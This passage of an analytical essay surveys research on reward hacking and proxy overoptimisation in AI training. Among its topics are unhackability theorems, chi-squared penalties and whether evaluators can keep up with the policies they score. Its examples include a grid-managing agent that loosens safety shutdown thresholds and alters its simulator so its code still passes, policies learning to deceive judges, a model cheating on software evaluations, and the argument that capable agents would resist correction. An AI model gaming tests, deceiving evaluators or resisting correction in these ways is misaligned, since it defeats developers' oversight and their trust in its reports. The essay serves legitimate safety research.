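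The rule requires a reliable upper bound on θ. If the bound is too high, training stops too early but remains safe, whereas a bound that is too low can give a result as bad as using no rule. Developers could estimate θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires the frequencies of all actions in all situations, which take a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment. For a language model, every unfinished text is a separate situation, so the exact calculation is infeasible.

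The law of Aouad and colleagues is easier to apply, since the number of comparisons is known and one search for the peak can set the scale. But it describes an average gain, so it does not protect against an unusually bad proxy. Early stopping protects against the worst case within the angle θ, but may be too conservative when a modest fall in quality would be tolerable. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a third use for their test, deciding when to collect more information about the true reward. A developer could then continue training with a better proxy instead of stopping for good.

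### Finding the limit that binds

Before spending more, a developer needs to know which constraint is limiting the proxy. Bottou and Bousquet's division of error into separate sources suggests changing one thing at a time. The labels, the policy's movement and the noise each need a separate test.

| Change | If it helps, the likely limit is | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger proxy on the same labels | Approximation error | The larger network may also have had better earlier training |
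| Train longer on the same labels | Optimisation error | Too much training can make the proxy memorise its examples |
| Use ten times as many comparisons of the same kind | Estimation error | New prompts may help more than new pairs |
| Collect several labels for each comparison | Random label noise | Repeats don't reveal a bias that all labellers share |
| Replace old comparisons with the same number from the current policy | Distribution shift | A policy that has already overoptimised may not recover |

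The developer should judge each variant by optimising a policy against it and checking the policy's outputs carefully. Neither the proxy score nor accuracy on old comparisons is a reliable substitute.

The developer also needs to find the best amount of optimisation separately for each variant. Suppose p = 1 and the developer always uses a KL budget of 3 nats. The ceiling is then 2.4σ with either 600 or 300,000 comparisons. The test would make extra labels look useless, when the KL budget was too small for them to help.

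Small changes are hard to detect. At p = 1, cutting the comparisons from 300,000 to 150,000 lowers the ceiling by less than 3%, while cutting them to 30,000 lowers it by 9%. Training on a tenth of the existing labels is therefore a more informative test than training on half, and it needs no new labels. The number of careful checks also limits precision. With 1,000 head-to-head judgements between two policies, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate of 52% could easily be due to chance.

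A fair test of repeated labels compares them with new pairs labeled at the same total cost. If three labels on each of 10,000 pairs produce a better policy than single labels on 30,000 pairs, noise is the more urgent problem. Which option works better depends on the noise level, as with the choice between repeating measurements and testing more candidates.

The binding limit can change after each improvement. In the illustration with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, doubling the parameters alone raises the total error from 0.020 to 0.025. Quadrupling the examples instead lowers it to 0.0125, and most of what remains is approximation error. Doubling the parameters then lowers the total to 0.010. A developer who tested model size only once, before adding examples, would have wrongly concluded that a larger model does not help.

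If none of the changes helps, the labels may reward the wrong thing. The developer can test this by having experts check a sample of the current policy's outputs with more time and information than the labellers had. If the experts disagree with the labellers mostly in one direction, the developer should spend the next part of the budget on better labels rather than more of them.

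## Would more compute and more evaluation remove the error?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that proxy error would shrink until it no longer mattered if a developer kept paying for larger proxies, more labels and more careful checks. Larger proxies withstand more optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found the improvement regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. Rafailov and colleagues report that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. More labels also help, though the returns diminished steeply in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues.

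Stronger models may also start with more knowledge of what people value. A language model trained on many arguments about honesty, medicine and fairness may already represent these ideas well. It would then only have to learn which ideas should count from a few thousand comparisons, whereas a network without that knowledge would have to learn the ideas themselves from the same comparisons.

The optimistic case doesn't require a perfect proxy, only one accurate enough for the optimisation applied to it. The coverage bound, √(C·s²), depends on both the proxy's error on the starting policy's outputs (s) and how far the policy has moved (C). The bound is 0.1 when s is 0.05 and C is 4, and also when s is 0.01 and C is 100. If developers can reduce s as fast as they increase √C, the remaining error stays small.

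### Labels that differ from intentions

More data reduces s only if the labels reflect what the developer wants. Suppose labellers pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and the developer doesn't care about confidence. The two answers should get the same score, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With 100 such labels the standard error of this estimate is 0.20, and with a million it is 0.002. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to zero. Optimisation would then amplify the bias, as with the tired labellers who preferred short answers.

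A larger proxy may not help. A capable model might be able to predict both what a careful expert would conclude and what a hurried labeller will choose, but training on the labeller's choices favours the second prediction. A large network might even do worse than a small one, by learning a subtle bias that the small one would miss. The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues can't show whether a larger proxy would help, because the gold model that supplied their labels also defined the true value, a limitation they acknowledge.

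Money can still close part of this gap if it buys a different kind of evaluation. Experts with an hour for each answer could discover that an answer's confidence no longer indicated its accuracy, and the developer could retrain on their judgements. This works where people would recognise the right answer given enough time and information. It doesn't settle what to optimise when people disagree about their aims, or when the system has changed their preferences.

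### Values that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do damage through what it omits, even if it measures everything it includes exactly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

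The table uses an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being, and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best true value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. Beyond the middle row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement. Measuring revenue and engagement more precisely would not change this, since the proxy already measures them accurately.

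Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level, for every increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, under these conditions:

- Large changes to the world in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses, along with some technical conditions.
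- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table it can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.5 points.
- The system keeps optimising the same proxy towards its highest possible score.

Recommender systems plausibly meet the first condition, since users have limited time. The third condition is less realistic, because companies stop training runs and revise their metrics. Reward models also differ from the example in that labellers judge an answer as a whole, so they can consider values that nobody listed. Such a proxy omits whatever the labellers can't observe, such as a security flaw in a working program or the effect of flattery on somebody's decisions a month later. A stronger judge might find the flaw, but no judge can observe next month's decisions by reading the answer.

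Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. First, if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the true value does. Second, people can keep updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, those are initially revenue and engagement, so the designers started with the right proxy but kept it too long. The second remedy works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, even if the proxy contains only two attributes at a time. But people still have to know which attributes matter most at each step, which may be as hard as measuring them.

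### Demanding that a proxy can never mislead

Nobody would need to limit the optimisation of a proxy if a policy that scored higher on it than another policy never scored lower on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot follows fixed plans. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can make random choices. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but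 has a lower true value (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When policies can act at random, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is simplest for a system that can choose between whole plans at random. If the proxy is unhackable, the best plan and the worst plan must be the same on both scores. Suppose another policy scores the same on the proxy as a 40% chance of the best plan and a 60% chance of the worst, but on the true reward it scores the same as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. An even chance of each plan then beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture on both scores, which makes the two rankings identical.

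The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions. Language models sample their words, so they come close to its setting, although a network of fixed size can't produce every possible policy. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy score. It no longer holds if we limit the choice to a finite list of policies, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original theorem lacked. A developer choosing among 20 finished policies has a finite list, but still has to find such a proxy.

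More compute won't make a learned proxy unhackable, since a single misordered pair of policies makes it hackable. But a hackable proxy can still be accurate enough to use. A proxy that is never off by more than 0.01 can easily be hackable, yet choosing the policy it ranks highest loses at most 0.02 in true value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value counts as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

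Even a perfect reward function would not remove the error if the system planned with an imperfect model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that errors in the predicted consequences can also reverse the ranking of two policies, and that restricting the system to a finite list of policies does not prevent this in general. It also derives a planning horizon within which the system is safe, under a relaxed definition that tolerates small reversals. As with the 2ε bound, a guarantee is possible once some loss is allowed.

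### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy needs for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and pursues a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They call average performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, set between the performance of two baselines. One is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and is useless but harmless. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

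To reach T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a)·D(T‖b)

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number b is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and b. The factor 1/a arises because the agent cannot bring about most outcomes, so the proxy has to identify many good ones in case the first few are unattainable.

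If T is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so getting them from comparisons alone would take billions of comparisons.

That total is less prohibitive if other sources of information count. Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, far less than the text used to train a large language model, though only some of that text contains information about human values. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because they describe each outcome as a detailed record of everything the agent will observe.

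The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. They argue that *a* would still be tiny, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. Suppose instead that one group contains every outcome in which the agent leaves the electricity grid alone and the grid runs as before. If the agent could achieve this in 90% of environments, *a* would be at least 0.9 and the requirement would fall to at most 4.4 bits. A safe proxy could still be hard to find, but the theorem would no longer rule one out.

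The other assumptions also fit present systems poorly. Developers revise their proxies, limit how far training moves the policy and usually stop training before release. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system with frozen parameters doesn't explicitly optimise the proxy once it is in use, and they leave its safety to future work. Their abstract nevertheless applies the results to any objective from modern industrial development. The theorem concerns expected value, so it does not show that catastrophe is highly probable.

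The paper is more convincing about a system that plans freely towards a fixed score. In its example, an agent that manages an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but they couldn't list every trick beforehand.

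Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that supports the optimist. However little information about the true reward is available, some proxy, optimised to the right limited strength, does better than the harmless baseline, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The proof doesn't include a method for finding that strength.

### A limit in principle

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a limit on optimisation because no budget can remove these errors entirely. Their argument has four steps:

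1. Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are never all zero, so a trained model doesn't fully satisfy its objective.
2. The objective is itself an imperfect statement of what people want.
3. Under strong optimisation, the resulting discrepancy can make the true value fall, and nobody can tell in advance when this will start.
4. Highly capable agents would gain from resisting correction, so passing that point could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

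The first two steps are sound for any realistic system, but an error that never reaches zero can still become too small to matter, so the argument depends mostly on the third step. For that step, Maier and colleagues rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose work they read as showing that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error has a heavier tail than the true value. They admit that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. In one of those cases, true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the dependence between error and true value can matter as much as the tail. The tests of open reward models found mostly light tails within the range tested. Maier and colleagues are right that developers can't rule out a harmful tail, but this doesn't make one the likely default.

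They also count optimisation error as part of the problem, and mention that developers often cause it deliberately by stopping early. Yet they recommend stopping early, with a safety margin, as one of their limits. Falling short of a flawed proxy's highest score can protect the true value. But if nobody can estimate when further optimisation would start to reduce that value, it is unclear how a developer would choose the margin.

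Developers can often find the turning point by checking the policy's outputs during training, even if they couldn't predict it. If the quality of summaries falls, they lose only the training run. When the first failure can't be undone, trial and error is unacceptable, and the case for setting a limit beforehand is much stronger. That case still depends on the claim that many different goals would lead an agent to resist control. Maier and colleagues note that David Thorstad and others dispute this claim.

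### When a correlated proxy is safe to optimise

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a standard that is easier to meet than unhackability. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

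In one traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times when cars drive normally. A policy that optimised average speed made the cars it controlled block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly but the cars stuck on the ramps never arrived.

Let r be the correlation, and measure the gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy would never do, then

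true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))]

where C is the coverage coefficient, calculated over situations and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues call C − 1 the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, and a developer can calculate it without measuring the new policy's true reward.

In the example of 10,000 candidates with one disastrous error, the correlation is 0.94, and a random choice has an average true value of 0.50.

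| Policy | C | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 5.3 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Best-of-100 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Always the top-scoring candidate | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bound proves that best-of-10 is an improvement. It is too conservative for best-of-100 and almost exact for the policy that always picks the bad candidate. A better proxy allows more optimisation, because the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.14 at 0.99. The bound therefore gives developers a usable version of the optimist's idea of a good-enough proxy.

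Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty on the χ² divergence and compared it with the usual KL penalty on actions. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher (less negative) is better. For the language model, they used a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Training on true reward |
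|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Penalising changes in actions alone failed with insulin because slightly smaller doses, repeated over time, led to very different glucose levels. The χ² penalty covered both the doses and the glucose levels. But this added safety could limit improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with 84% for traffic and 86% for insulin.

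The results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the table shows the best penalty strength for each setting, judged by the true reward. A developer would have to estimate r from a sample of careful checks and might set the penalty wrongly. The theorem guarantees only that the method won't do worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking and proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback meets this standard.

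### Whether evaluators improve as fast as the systems they score

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies to movement away from a particular base policy. If a developer makes the improved policy the new base and optimises again, the old correlation may no longer hold, and somebody has to measure it again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy likewise works only if people can update the proxy in time. The dispute about larger budgets is therefore mostly about whether evaluators can improve as fast as the systems they score.

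Progress in AI improves evaluators as well as policies, because developers can build both from the same models. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained by a judge learned to solve more mathematics problems than the judge could. Retraining defeated the attack that Bukharin and colleagues built in 2025. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the gap between the judge's reward and the truth did not grow during training. The first and third successes involved questions with definite answers, though, and the second involved a known attack.

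The evidence is less encouraging where a full check is difficult. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to deceive the stronger gold model. Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges sometimes trained worse policies, so judges' rising benchmark scores can't show that evaluators are keeping up. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, which are closer to the work developers want from AI agents, but the model's cheating prevented METR from robustly estimating its ability.

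None of these experiments follows evaluators and policies through several generations. Most train one policy against one fixed judge, so training can exploit weaknesses that a developer might have repaired. A more direct test would enlarge both models in fixed proportion, retrain the judge on new outputs each time, and have people with ample time check the results. If the true value peaked later and higher in each generation, the evaluators would be improving fast enough to keep up with the policies. An earlier peak would mean they were not, even if every new judge were more accurate than the last.

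More compute may reduce the error more on some tasks than on others, because it doesn't speed up every part of an evaluation. Developers can use it to run more software tests or debates between models, but they can't learn this week whether a drug prolongs life over the next ten months, or how a year of advice will affect the person who receives it. If systems produce drugs or advice faster than people can observe the effects, developers will have to rely on early signs for a growing share of what they optimise.
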